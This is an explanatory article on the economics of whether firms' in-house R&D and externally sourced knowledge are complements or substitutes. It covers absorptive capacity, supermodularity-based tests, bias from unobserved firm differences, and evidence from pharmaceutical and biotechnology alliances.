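# Complementarity between in-house R&amp;D and external knowledge sourcing

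## Why firms both do research and buy it

Firms that depend on technology get their technical knowledge in two ways. They employ scientists and engineers to produce it through in-house research and development (R&D), and they obtain it from outside by licensing inventions, commissioning research, acquiring companies, forming alliances, hiring people or reading published work. Economists call the second way external knowledge sourcing, and many shorten the pair to "make" and "buy". Most large firms do both. Economists disagree about whether each activity makes the other more valuable or whether one can substitute for the other.

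A drug company that wants a new medicine for high cholesterol can have its own chemists look for a compound, pay another company for the right to develop and sell an existing one (known as in-licensing), or buy that company. Pfizer relied on its own laboratories first and then made an acquisition. Its cholesterol drug Lipitor brought in US$13.8 billion a year at its peak, and according to the consultancy EY, Pfizer spent nearly a decade and billions of dollars preparing for those sales to fall. Its scientists did not find a successor. In 2009 Pfizer paid US$68 billion for Wyeth and gained vaccines and the biological drug Enbrel, but these did not fill the whole gap in revenue. EY, which advises companies on deals, concludes that large drug companies do better to buy new products from small specialised firms. The case is equally consistent with other conclusions, because it does not show whether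 Pfizer's own research helped it to judge and develop what it bought.

Manufacturers outside the drug industry also rely on outside inventions. Arora, Cohen and Walsh (2016), in *The Acquisition and Commercialization of Invention in American Manufacturing*, found that 49% of innovating manufacturers had got their most important new product from an outside source, often a customer, a supplier or a technology specialist. Customers were the most common source, but Arora and colleagues judged inventions from technology specialists to be worth more. They also estimated that the share of manufacturers that innovate would fall from 18% to 10% if outside inventions were unavailable. They used a multinomial logit, a model of choice among several options. When one option is removed, such a model normally redistributes the firms that chose it among the remaining options in proportion to how common those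 already are. Because most manufacturers do not innovate, the model moves most of the displaced firms into that group and few into inventing for themselves. The estimate is therefore a fair measure of how much firms now rely on outside inventions, but it does not reliably predict what they would do without them.

### Routes to outside knowledge

*In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2003) lists licensing, contracted research, acquisitions and the recruitment of researchers as the typical ways firms acquire external knowledge. Firms can also use alliances and published work. These routes differ considerably in what a firm pays, whether rivals get the same knowledge, and how much the firm deals with the people who understand it.

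| Route | Cost | Exclusivity | Contact with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A fee, often with later royalties | Whatever the contract grants | Slight, unless the seller agrees to give technical help |
| Research contract | A fee for a defined task | The client usually keeps the results | Regular while the work lasts |
| Acquisition | The price of a whole company, including parts the buyer does not want | Full, for whatever the company owns | Close, as long as its staff stay |
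| Alliance | A share of the costs and the time of the firm's own staff | Shared with the partner | Close, in both directions |
| Hiring | Salaries and a period of settling in | Weak, since people can leave again | Continuous |
| Published work | Reading time | None | None |

Published work is the cheapest of these routes but requires the most effort from the reader. Studies of external sourcing often cover only one or two routes, and a result about licences may not hold for hiring or reading published work.

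### Complements and substitutes

Two activities are complements if doing more of one raises the gain from doing more of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that gain. Suppose two drug companies are alike except that only one has a research laboratory. Research and licensing are complements if a licence adds more to the profits of the company with the laboratory, and substitutes if it adds less. A company can profit from both its laboratory and its licences even when they are substitutes and each makes the other less valuable.

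The distinction matters most when outside knowledge becomes cheaper or more plentiful, because a firm should then expand its own research if the two activities are complements and cut it if they are substitutes. AI developers face a version of this choice. Outsiders do much of the research on AI safety and publish a good deal of it, so a developer could in principle read the papers and keep only a small safety team. Whether that would be a saving or a mistake depends on how much the developer needs its own team to make use of the outside work.

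### The case for substitution

One reason to expect in-house and external research to be substitutes is that they can duplicate each other. A firm that can buy a result has no need to produce it. Similarly, a company that holds a licence for an effective cholesterol drug gains less from discovering another, because the two would compete for the same patients.

In the theory of transaction-cost economists such as Oliver Williamson, a firm compares the cost of having its own staff do a piece of work with the cost of buying it, including the cost of writing and enforcing the contract, and chooses the cheaper option. The theory therefore treats making and buying as alternatives. Cassiman and Veugelers, citing Williamson and Gary Pisano's 1990 work, take this as a reason to think that outside knowledge may replace a firm's own R&D.

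Mowery (1995) explains in *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D* why contracts for research go wrong. A specialised project often requires equipment or skills that have little use elsewhere. Once one party has paid for them, the other can threaten to break the contract to extract better terms, a problem economists call hold-up. Few laboratories can do such work, so the client cannot easily switch to another. No contract can cover every result an open-ended project might produce. Routine services, such as analysing a sample of material, raise few of these difficulties, so the theory implies that firms will buy routine work and keep uncertain work in-house.

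This substitution applies only to individual tasks. Doing research in-house and buying it can be alternatives for each task and still be complements for the firm as a whole. For example, a drug company that sends its toxicity tests to a contractor has replaced its own testing, but quick and cheap tests may well make its chemists more productive.

### The case for complementarity

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, proposed that firms do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories as well as to produce new information, which economists had traditionally seen as the only product of R&D. They introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for this ability to learn from others. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and argued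 that it depends largely on what the firm already knows.

The underlying argument comes from psychology. People store new facts by linking them to concepts they already have, so those who know more about a subject learn more of it. In one experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learnt another, LISP, much more effectively than students who began with LISP. Firms have an additional difficulty because the person who finds outside knowledge is often not the person who must use it. A scientist can monitor the literature and explain it to colleagues, but those colleagues need some background of their own to follow the explanation.

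Even complete technical documents can need adapting before a firm can use them. Mowery repeats an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which Britain supplied the United States with plans for the jet engine during the Second World War, and redrawing them to fit American practice took ten months. He also cites a 1963 survey showing that Japanese manufacturers devoted about a third of their R&D spending to adapting foreign technology and related work.

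Cohen and Levinthal think a firm can buy only some of the absorptive capacity it needs by hiring experts or acquiring a company that employs them. Much of what a firm needs to know to apply outside knowledge is about the firm itself: its products, its routines, and who in it knows what. Most of this is unwritten, and newcomers learn it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study by Lee and Allen, who found long delays before new technical staff became integrated, particularly in product and process development. Hiring is therefore a form of external sourcing that depends on the firm's existing staff.

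Cohen and Levinthal put the argument into a model. In simplified form it is

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*M*) × (*S* + *T*)

where *z* is the firm's stock of technical knowledge, *M* is its own R&D, *S* is the knowledge that leaks from competitors, *T* is the knowledge that comes from outside the industry, and *γ* is absorptive capacity, which rises with *M*. One more unit of *T* adds *γ* units to the firm's knowledge, and *γ* is larger in a firm that does more research. As far as the production of knowledge goes, the two are complements. Profit is a different matter. If each further piece of knowledge is worth less than the one before, as with the second cholesterol compound, outside knowledge also reduces what the firm earns from its own discoveries. Both effects can operate at once, and reasoning alone cannot establish which is larger.

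A firm's ability to absorb outside knowledge, *γ*, depends more on its own R&D in some settings than in others. Where anyone can use the outside knowledge without special expertise, a firm's own R&D does not help it absorb that knowledge, and this reason for complementarity disappears. Cohen and Levinthal expect own research to matter more when the outside knowledge is complex, when it builds on earlier findings, when the field moves fast, and when the source did not have the firm's needs in mind. The last condition applies to a university laboratory doing basic research but usually not to an equipment supplier.

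Cohen and Levinthal tested whether firms do research partly to learn, using the R&D spending of 1,719 business units in 318 American firms from 1975 to 1977. R&D managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of eleven sciences was to their line of business. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where the relevant science is harder to take in. In one of the estimates, each extra point of relevance for a basic science such as physics was associated with an increase in R&D spending of 0.189% of sales, while each extra point for an applied science such as metallurgy was associated with a decrease of 0.080% of sales. The difference was statistically significant under all three estimation methods. Cohen and Levinthal also found that firms in chemicals and electrical equipment spent more on R&D where knowledge leaked more freely to rivals, although this result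 narrowly missed significance under one method.

That last finding runs against the older view that a firm has less reason to make discoveries if rivals can use them. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, trace this view to the idea of knowledge as a public good. With absorptive capacity, leaks also encourage research, because only a firm that does research can exploit what leaks from others.

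The test is rather indirect, however. Cohen and Levinthal inferred learning from spending and did not measure what firms took in from outside or what they earned from it. They also had to assume that basic science is harder to learn than applied science. Computer science, which they had classed as applied, behaved more like a basic science. They attributed this to its rapid progress, which is plausible, but they offered that explanation after seeing the result.

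### Early evidence

Researchers had noticed that firms combined in-house and outside work well before anyone modelled it. In project SAPPHO, a group at the University of Sussex compared pairs of innovations aimed at the same market, one a commercial success and the other a failure. *Diffusion of Technical Innovation* (Freeman, 1971) reports on the first 29 pairs, from chemicals and scientific instruments. The successful innovators made more effective use of outside technology and scientific advice, even though they did more of the work in-house. They usually put a larger team and more money into developing the product, even when they were the smaller firm. The overall size of a firm's R&D department had no apparent connection with success.

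*SAPPHO updated* (Rothwell, Freeman and colleagues, 1974) extended the comparison to 43 pairs and confirmed the main findings, though use of outside technology was the weakest of the five leading differences. The larger sample included the original pairs, so it was only partly a fresh test. Freeman's group had taken 201 measures of each pair, so a few differences would appear by chance, and Freeman acknowledged that the choice of pairs might be biased. The comparison also doesn't show complementarity, because outside advice and in-house effort might each have improved the odds of success separately, without either making the other more useful. Ruling that out would require innovators who had plenty of one and little of the other.

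Mowery looks at the market for research. In the United States, independent laboratories that sold their services had been losing ground to in-house research for decades when the economist George Stigler predicted in 1956 that they would expand rapidly as research grew. They employed 15.2% of the scientific professionals in American industrial research in 1921 and 6.9% in 1946, although their staff had grown in absolute numbers. They mostly sold simple services, and many of their customers already had laboratories. Between 1930 and 1940, 43.6% of the Battelle Institute's clients had their own laboratories, as did 51.8% of the Mellon Institute's and 22.8% of Arthur D. Little's, all well above the share among firms generally. For more complex projects, the share rose to 69.6% at Arthur D. Little but only to 47% at Battelle.

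According to Mowery, a client needs expertise to choose a contractor, judge the work, and even pose a problem that a contractor could solve, and then needs more expertise to apply the answer. In-house laboratories of the time also watched for outside inventions and advised managers on which patents to buy. This explanation describes absorptive capacity without using the term. It fits the clients that had laboratories, but it fits Arthur D. Little's clients less well, since more than three quarters of them had none.

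### Why doing both is weak evidence

A firm with a laboratory may hire contractors simply because it has more technical problems than a firm without one. It may also be larger or richer, or work in a field where science has just opened up new products, and any of these would lead it to spend more on both research and licences. Cassiman and Veugelers therefore warn that a positive correlation between doing research and buying it is not sufficient to establish complementarity. Such a correlation is not necessary either. If the firms with the best scientists have the least money left for licences, the two activities could make each other much more productive and still seldom occur together.

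The mix of in-house and external research also changes for reasons that may be unrelated to complementarity. After the Second World War, large American firms relied more on their own laboratories and less on outside technology, a shift Mowery attributes partly to stricter antitrust policy. A comparison of the 1930s with the 1950s might therefore wrongly suggest that in-house and external research had become less complementary.

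Inferring complementarity from firms' behaviour also requires that firms choose reasonably well, and Cohen and Levinthal give reason to doubt that they do. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer recognise what it is missing, so it sees no reason to start again, and catching up meanwhile grows more expensive. They call this "lockout". Such a firm would neither do research in the field nor buy it, no matter how much it would gain from doing both.

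## What complementarity means and how it can be tested

To decide whether in-house research and bought knowledge are complements, economists compare the payoffs of four kinds of firm: one that does neither, one that only does research, one that only buys, and one that does both. Write Π(*m*, *b*) for the payoff, where *m* is 1 if the firm does its own research and 0 if not, and *b* is 1 if it buys outside knowledge and 0 if not. The two activities are complements if

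Π(1,1) − Π(0,1) ≥ Π(1,0) − Π(0,0)

The left side of the inequality is what research adds for a firm that also buys, and the right side is what it adds for a firm that does not. Suppose the payoff is 0 for neither activity, 2 for research alone, 1 for buying alone and 5 for both. Research then adds 4 for a firm that buys and 2 for a firm that does not. Similarly, buying adds 3 for a firm that does research and 1 for a firm that does not. The difference is 2 in both cases, and it equals the joint payoff minus the two single payoffs plus the payoff for neither: 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. Statisticians call this number the interaction. If the joint payoff were 3, the interaction would be zero and the payoffs would simply add up. If it were 2.5, the activities would be substitutes. The inequality also holds when the interaction is zero, so most tests look for a strictly positive one.

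Firms also choose how much to spend. If a firm spends *M* on its own research and *B* on outside knowledge, the two are complements when the cross-partial derivative of the payoff, ∂²Π/∂*M*∂*B*, is not negative. This means the return on an extra pound of research does not fall as the firm buys more outside knowledge. Strictly, the condition has to hold at every level of spending, but two activities can be complements for small budgets and substitutes for large ones.

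A payoff function that meets the condition is called supermodular. The idea comes from the mathematics of ordered sets, which Arthur Veinott and Donald Topkis turned into a theory of optimisation in the 1970s, as Mohnen and Röller (2003) recount in *Complementarities in Innovation Policy*. Any two combinations of activities yield two new ones, one with the higher level of each activity and one with the lower level of each. The function is supermodular if the payoffs of the new combinations always sum to at least as much as those of the original two. If the original two are "research only" and "buying only", the new ones are "both" and "neither", which gives the inequality above. The definition does not require quantities that vary smoothly, so it also applies to yes-or-no decisions. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts brought supermodularity into the study of firms in 1990 with an analysis of modern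 manufacturing, and in 1995 used it to examine the strategy and structure of the Lincoln Electric Company.

The blog post *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (2012) quotes Milgrom and Roberts's conclusion that changing a few elements of a system of complementary activities at a time "may even have negative payoffs". If research in the example costs 2.5 and licences cost 1.5, either alone loses 0.5, but the two together earn 1. A manager who tried each separately would therefore give up both. The costs determine what the firm does but not whether the activities are complements, because a cost of one activity alone appears on both sides of the inequality or on neither.

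### Three tests

Researchers can't observe the same firm in all four situations at once, so they have to infer the interaction from firms' choices or results. Two of the usual tests use choices, which makes them adoption tests.

The simpler test is whether the two activities are correlated across firms. Cassiman and Veugelers, whose study of Belgian manufacturers is the leading application of these methods to in-house R&D and external sourcing, derive the test by assuming that firms choose the best combination available and operate in different conditions. For example, some industries have more publicly available information than others, which can make a firm's own research more productive and also help it find technology worth buying. If the activities are complements, a firm that expands one for this reason gains more from the other, so the two should rise and fall together across firms.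 In practice, researchers first remove the influence of size, industry and other recorded characteristics on each choice, and then correlate what is left. The test also assumes that no unrecorded factor favours both activities.

The exclusion test guards against unrecorded factors by using a recorded one that directly favours only one activity. If research costs 4.5 and licences cost 1.5 in the earlier example, no combination makes a profit, so the firm does neither. When a subsidy cuts the cost of research to 2.5, the firm does both, so it starts to buy licences although their price has not changed. If the payoffs merely added up, the firm would buy licences only if their payoff of 1 exceeded their price of 1.5, and cheaper research could not change that decision. Economists define complements among consumer goods similarly. Iaria and Wang's *Inferring Complementarity from Correlations Rather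 than Structural Estimation* gives the standard criterion that two products are complements if a higher price for one reduces demand for the other.

The test is valid only if the factor has no direct effect on the second activity. Cassiman and Veugelers suggest using the effectiveness of secrecy, which lets a firm keep the benefits of its own research and should affect its buying of technology only indirectly. That is reasonable, but sellers may also be more willing to show their technology to a firm that keeps secrets well, in which case secrecy would also have a direct effect on buying.

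In *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, Hong, Kueng and Yang used regional differences in Canadian income tax, which firms do not control, to predict which firms would adopt performance pay. Where tax rises more steeply with earnings, it takes more of any bonus and so makes performance pay less attractive, but it has no obvious direct effect on who makes decisions inside a firm. The researchers found that adopting performance pay led firms to delegate more decisions, mainly to managers, and concluded that the two practices are complements. However, performance pay was also associated with more outsourcing and fewer layers of hierarchy. One of those changes might have led to the delegation, and an exclusion test on two practices cannot rule that out.

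The performance test uses results. A researcher sorts firms into the four groups, averages a measure of success such as profit or sales of new products, adjusts for recorded differences, and calculates the interaction from the averages. In a regression this amounts to estimating

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*m* + *β*₂*b* + *β*₃*mb* + *ε*

where *y* is the firm's result, *ε* stands for everything unrecorded that affects it, and *β*₃ is the interaction. Firms need not choose well for this to work. The test assumes instead that the unrecorded influences on results are unrelated to the reasons why firms ended up in one group or another. It also covers only the benefits that *y* measures. If a firm that does both saves money by using one team of patent lawyers, sales of new products will not reflect the saving.

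The adoption and performance tests work best under different conditions. If every firm had the same payoffs and costs and chose the best combination, all firms would be in one group, and the performance test would have no other group to compare it with. If firms chose at random, the performance test could still estimate the payoffs, but the adoption test would be uninformative. Masschelein and Moers, in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, varied how well firms choose in simulated data and found that the adoption test was more reliable than the performance test, including when they left out a factor that affected both practices. Marc Carree, Boris Lokshin and René Belderbos (2011) had preferred to test performance directly. They regarded correlated choices as supporting evidence at best, because managers may not know which combinations work. A simulation can't settle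 this for real firms, because its outcome depends on how large the hidden differences are and how the researchers built them in.

### How unseen differences mislead the tests

In a hypothetical sample of 500 firms, research adds 2 to any firm's results and buying external knowledge adds 1. These payoffs simply add up when a firm does both, so there is no complementarity. One hundred of the firms are well managed, but the data do not record this. Good management adds 5 to a firm's results whatever else it does, and also makes it cheaper to run a laboratory and negotiate licences. Each well-managed firm therefore has an 80% chance of doing research and, independently, an 80% chance of buying. For the other 400 firms, both chances are 20%.

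| What the firm does | Well-managed firms | Other firms | All firms | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | 16 | 80 | 7.0 |
| Research only | 16 | 64 | 80 | 3.0 |
| Buying only | 16 | 64 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Neither | 4 | 256 | 260 | 0.1 |

Half of the firms that do research also buy external knowledge, compared with 24% of those that do not, so a correlation test would indicate complementarity. A performance test would too, because 7.0 − 3.0 − 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1, about as large as the genuine interaction in the first example. Well-managed firms make up four fifths of the firms that do both and a fifth of those that do only one, so the effects of management appear in the comparison as effects of combining the two activities.

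The performance test can err in either direction. With 400 well-managed firms and 100 others, the same calculation gives −2.1, and the activities look like substitutes. With 250 of each, it correctly gives zero, although the comparison still greatly overstates what each activity adds by itself. Mohnen and Röller argue that an omitted factor biases a test of complementarity only if it is correlated with the combination of the two activities. The condition is slightly stricter, because that correlation must also exceed what the factor's links with each activity separately would produce. In the case with 250 of each, good management is far more common among firms that do both, but no more than those separate links would produce, so the estimated interaction is still correct.

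Hidden differences between firms can also conceal complementarity. Suppose the payoffs before costs are again 0 for neither activity, 2 for research alone, 1 for buying technology alone and 5 for both, and that there are two kinds of firm. The first has good scientists but no contact with sellers of technology, so research costs it 1 and buying costs it 5. It earns 1 from research alone and would lose 1 by doing both. The second has good contacts but no laboratory, so research costs it 6 and buying costs it 0.5. It earns 0.5 from buying alone and would lose 1.5 by doing both. Every firm chooses exactly one activity, so the correlation between the activities is perfectly negative even though each adds 2 to the value of the other. The performance test can't correct the mistake, because no firm does both and none does neither.

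### Estimating choices and results together

Cassiman and Veugelers take their warning about correlations from Arora's *Testing for complementarities in reduced-form regressions* (1996). Arora cites a study of how Indian industry combined producing technology with purchasing it, so this combination was among the questions at issue from the start. According to Mohnen and Röller, he also pointed out that regressions of each choice on outside factors cannot separate the interactions among more than two activities. This limitation affects Hong and colleagues' result.

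Two years later Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, worked out the direction of the errors. They modelled a firm that chooses several practices at once, with costs and returns that the researcher cannot fully observe. The sign of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns to them are correlated. They showed that several of the usual procedures are biased in the same direction for some patterns of hidden differences. A study that finds complementarity with both an adoption test and a performance test may therefore be wrong both times for the same reason, as it would be with the 500 firms in the table.

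Their remedy is to estimate the results and the choices as one system of equations, which requires outside factors that shift the choices but are unrelated to the unobserved returns. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, describes these as activity-specific instruments. A tax credit for research that only some regions offer might be the instrument for research, and a legal change that makes licences cheaper in some industries might be the instrument for buying. Some firms then do research because of their region, and some buy because of their industry, and neither reason is related to how well they are managed. The researcher can compare how much research adds at firms that bought because of the legal change with how much it adds at firms the change did not affect.

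Estimating firms' choices and results together also lets a researcher test the assumption that firms choose well. If firms maximise profit, the gains that appear in their results should also explain their choices. Klein quotes a passage in which Athey and Stern contrast this with theories from sociology, where firms change slowly and competition removes the ill-adapted, or where managers are systematically wrong about their own practices. Athey and Stern's framework allows for all of these possibilities.

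Suitable instruments are hard to find. Klein notes that the paper is technical and contains no empirical analysis. Mohnen and Röller had trouble finding instruments when they used a European innovation survey. They suspected reverse causation, with innovation leading firms to report more obstacles, and looked for instruments to check. To protect confidentiality, the statistical office had averaged the figures over groups of three firms, so Mohnen and Röller could not match the firms to other records. They had to use other answers from the same survey, and conceded that innovation probably affected many of these too.

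Yes-or-no choices create a further difficulty. If research costs 2.5 and licences cost 1.5, each is worthwhile only if the firm also chooses the other. A model with one equation for each choice, and the other choice as an explanatory factor, then allows both "neither" and "both" as outcomes for the same firm, so its probabilities no longer add up to one. In *Testing for complementarity when strategies are dichotomous*, Miravete and Pernías (2010) proved that Arora's test cannot be extended to two yes-or-no choices for a similar reason. One solution is to model a single choice among the four combinations, with the firm comparing their total payoffs. In *Using a multinomial probit to test for complementarity*, Fares (2014) showed that such a model can estimate the complementarity between two activities separately from the correlation between their unobserved payoffs. This separation relies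 on assuming that the unobserved payoffs are normally distributed, and is more convincing when the data also contain a factor that directly affects only one activity.

Other economists model the whole decision. Kretschmer, Miravete and Pernias (2012), in *Competitive Pressure and the Adoption of Complementary Innovations*, studied French car dealers after a 2002 European reform ended their exclusive territories, and jointly estimated which software they adopted and how many cars they sold. In an earlier version, they concluded that dealers concentrate on one type of innovation as they grow, even after allowing for unobserved differences between dealers. The reform helps the estimation because dealers did not choose it, but it reached all of them at once, so the estimate still relies heavily on the model. An Oxford working paper, *Testing for production with complementarities*, derives the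 exact conditions under which a firm's purchases, at known prices, are consistent with profit maximisation and complementary inputs. Researchers can apply this test without specifying a production function, but they need prices, which studies of research and outside knowledge rarely have.

### Levels and logarithms

Even with perfect data, the answer can depend on the scale on which a researcher measures results. Suppose output is 10 for firms that do neither activity, 20 for research only, 15 for buying only and 30 for both. In levels the activities are complements, because 30 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 5. Research adds 10 units for a firm that does not buy and 15 for one that does. In proportional terms, though, research doubles output in either case, and buying raises it by half in either case. The logarithms therefore merely add up:

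ln 30 − ln 20 − ln 15 + ln 10 = ln(300/300) = 0

If output with both were 28, the sign of the interaction would depend on the scale. The interaction would be +3 in levels and about −0.07 in logarithms, so a researcher using levels would report complements, while one using logarithms would report substitutes from the same four numbers.

For a firm deciding whether to spend a given sum on research, the level of the outcome matters because the firm has to compare the money it gains with the money it spends. Economists often prefer logarithms because a few very large firms would otherwise dominate the estimates, but an interaction of zero in logarithms is compatible with quite strong complementarity in money. If the outcome is instead the percentage of sales from new products, it cannot exceed 100%. A firm already near that ceiling has little room to gain from a second activity, so the two activities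 will tend to look like substitutes.

The choice of formula can even decide the answer before the researcher sees any data. Economists often describe production with the Cobb-Douglas function,

*Y* = *A* × *M*^*β* × *B*^*γ*

where *Y* is output, *A* is general efficiency, and *β* and *γ* are the percentage gains in output from 1% more research and 1% more outside knowledge. Its cross-partial derivative is *βγY*/(*MB*), which is positive whenever both activities are productive. Taking logarithms gives ln *Y* = ln *A* + *β* ln *M* + *γ* ln *B*, which has no interaction term at all. Anyone who fits this function has assumed complementarity in levels and neutrality in logarithms, and no estimate of *β* and *γ* can contradict either. The function also implies that a firm with no outside knowledge produces nothing. To let the data decide, a researcher has to add a term for the two activities together,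 as the more flexible translog function does.

### More than two activities

The value of combining research with licences may depend on whether the firm also has alliances. With three activities, a researcher therefore has to check the inequality for research and licences both among firms with alliances and among firms without them. With *n* activities, each pair needs 2^(*n*−2) inequalities. Four activities form six pairs with four inequalities each, or 24 in total. Topkis proved that checking all the pairs is enough, so groups of three or four need no separate conditions. If some of a pair's inequalities hold and others fail, the pair is neither complementary nor substitutable in general.

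Mohnen and Röller used such a test to find out whether innovation policies are complements, with data from a 1992 survey of 5,451 firms in Ireland, Denmark, Germany and Italy. Since the survey did not record policies, they used four obstacles that policy might remove: lack of finance, lack of skilled staff, lack of opportunities to cooperate with others, and regulation. They classed each obstacle as high or low for each firm, which gives 16 combinations, and estimated how innovative firms were in each. For every pair of obstacles, they then measured how far the estimates lay from the nearest set of values that would satisfy all four inequalities. The exact critical value is laborious to compute with four inequalities, so they used published bounds. At the 10% significance level, a distance below 1.642 means the data are consistent with complementarity, one above 7.094 means they are not,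 and anything in between is inconclusive.

The test takes complementarity as its null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data are strongly inconsistent with it. Imprecise estimates rarely provide strong enough evidence for rejection, so the test can "accept" complementarity merely because the sample is small. Mohnen and Röller therefore run a second test with substitution as the null hypothesis. The result is clear when a pair passes one test and fails the other. Even so, some of their combinations contained few firms. Only 1.0% of firms, or about 55, reported problems with both cooperation and regulation but nothing else.

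If two obstacles to innovation are complements, their remedies are complements too. Mohnen and Röller misread complementary obstacles as meaning that a government need remove only one of them. Suppose innovation is 10 with no obstacles, 5 with either one alone and 3 with both. The obstacles are complements in the technical sense, because 3 + 10 is more than 5 + 5. Starting with both, removing one obstacle raises innovation by 2, while removing both raises it by 7. The remedies are always complements in such cases because swapping the labels "obstacle" and "no obstacle" for both variables leaves the inequality unchanged.

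Carree, Lokshin and Belderbos proposed a simpler method that needs only an ordinary regression. They rearrange the equation so that each inequality for a pair corresponds to a single coefficient. The pair counts as complementary if at least one of these coefficients is significantly positive and none is significantly negative. Testing several coefficients makes it more likely that one will appear significantly positive by chance, so they use a stricter threshold for positive coefficients. For an overall significance level of 10%, the *t*-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) must exceed 1.96 with three activities and 2.24 with four, instead of the usual 1.65.

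They compared this with the common shortcut of testing one interaction term and ignoring the other activities, using simulated data sets of 1,000 and 5,000 firms in which they knew the right answer. Their method was more accurate in the large majority of settings. The shortcut did better when the activities explained little of the variation in results and the sample was small. In such data with 1,000 firms, it gave the right answer 63.5% of the time for three activities and 71.0% for four. Real innovation results are hard to predict, so this exception may apply to many actual studies. The simulated firms also had no hidden differences that affected both their choices and their results. The comparison therefore concerns precision, and unobserved management quality can still bias a test of many inequalities as much as a test of one.

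*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on complementarities in organisations, recommends studying many elements of a firm together, since a few may not represent the whole system. The theory supports this, but the data requirements grow very quickly. Six activities produce 64 combinations and 240 inequalities, and in a survey of a thousand firms many of those combinations would contain few or no firms.

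## Evidence from firms' choices to make, buy or do both

The growth of biotechnology in the 1980s gave economists many such choices to study. University scientists had made the main discoveries, and within about a decade professors and investors founded more than a thousand small companies to exploit them. These companies were good at laboratory research but usually lacked the money and experience to test a drug on patients and sell it. Large drug and chemical companies had the money and experience, but most had come late to the new science. The large companies could build up their own research, make deals with the small ones, or do both.

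### Links among large companies and biotechnology firms

In *Complementarity and External Linkages*, Arora and Gambardella (1990) studied 81 large American, European and Japanese chemical and drug producers between 1983 and 1989. They counted four kinds of link: agreements with other firms, research agreements with universities, minority shareholdings in small biotechnology firms, and acquisitions of such firms. Arora and Gambardella (1995) explain in *The Division of Innovative Labor in Biotechnology* why these links might be complements. An agreement with another firm usually develops one particular discovery, while a university agreement gives access to basic science and possible recruits. A shareholding lets the large company watch a small firm's research and perhaps get ahead of rivals, and an acquisition brings the small firm's expertise in-house. In 1986, for example, American Home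 Products combined two kinds of link by buying 13.5% of California Biotechnology and agreeing to work with it on heart drugs, veterinary treatments and drug delivery.

Arora and Gambardella used the correlation test and found that companies with more of one kind of link also had more of the others, even after controlling for company characteristics. Size and nationality explained little. Companies differed more in how many links they formed than in which kinds. However, a company whose directors were enthusiastic about biotechnology would probably have signed more deals of every kind, even if the links were not complementary.

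All four links are ways of buying knowledge, so the analysis tests whether purchases complement each other, not whether they complement in-house research. It includes in-house knowledge, measured by patents, only as one of the companies' characteristics. Companies with more of it formed more links. Ceccagnoli, Graham and colleagues (2010), in *Productivity and the role of complementary assets in firms' demand for technology*, list this result among the research on complementarity between internal R&D and bought technology. The result suggests such complementarity, but deals with biotechnology firms can also lead to patents, so the links may have increased the companies' patents instead.

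Companies also bought biotechnology firms for opposite reasons. Eli Lilly, an early entrant and one of the most research-intensive drug companies, bought Hybritech in 1986 for its special skill in monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of an antibody that binds to one target. In the same year Bristol-Myers, which was stronger in marketing than in research, bought Genetic Systems and Oncogen to gain the general expertise in biotechnology that it lacked. A count of acquisitions does not distinguish purchases that add to a company's research from those that make up for a shortage of it.

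### Evaluating outside knowledge and using it

Cohen and Levinthal treated the "ability to evaluate and utilize outside knowledge" as a single capacity. In *Evaluating technological information and utilizing it*, Arora and Gambardella (1994) separated the ability to evaluate from the ability to utilize and argued that the two have opposite effects on the number of links.

Their model starts with a small biotechnology firm that offers a large company a project, such as a protein involved in a disease. The company can fund further research and later license the result if it looks promising. In effect it buys an option, at a price of at most 5–10% of what it costs to bring a drug to market. It must decide before it knows how good the project is, and it accepts if the expected value exceeds the price. A company that is better able to use outside knowledge, because it can run the trials and already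 sells drugs in that field, earns more from a successful project, so it finds more projects worth the price and enters more of them. A company that is better at evaluating outside knowledge makes more accurate forecasts and rejects projects that a less informed company would have accepted. It therefore enters fewer projects, but they are better on average.

Suppose small firms offer a company ten projects at a price of 1 each. Five are good and five are worthless.

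| | Good projects are worth 1.5 to the company | Good projects are worth 4 to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell good from bad | No links, gain of 0 | 10 links, gain of 10 |
| Can tell good from bad | 5 links, gain of 2.5 | 5 links, gain of 15 |

If a company cannot tell good projects from bad ones, a better ability to use them raises its number of links from zero to ten, because the average project is then worth 2 instead of 0.75. If good projects are worth 4, a better ability to evaluate projects cuts the number of links from ten to five and raises the gain from 10 to 15. If good projects are worth only 1.5, it raises the number of links from zero to five. The prediction that better evaluation leads to fewer links therefore holds only if the average project is worth its price even to a company that cannot tell good from bad. That is plausible for biotechnology if the options were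 as cheap as Arora and Gambardella say.

The number of links is therefore a poor guide to whether in-house science and outside knowledge are complements. They are complements in the right-hand column, because a company gains more from dealing with outsiders if it has scientists who can evaluate projects. But a company with such scientists would lose 1 from a sixth project, whereas a company without them would gain 1 on average. Anyone who looked only at the number of links would conclude that in-house science was a substitute for outside knowledge.

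Arora and Gambardella tested the model on the 26 largest American drug companies. They measured a company's ability to use outside knowledge by its R&D spending as a share of sales and by the number of biotechnology patents it had applied for in the United States. They measured its ability to evaluate that knowledge by the number of scientific papers its staff published, relative to sales. As they predicted, companies with higher R&D spending and more patents had more links, and companies with more papers had fewer. Agreements with universities did not follow this pattern, which Arora and Gambardella took as a sign that companies used them to build their own competence.

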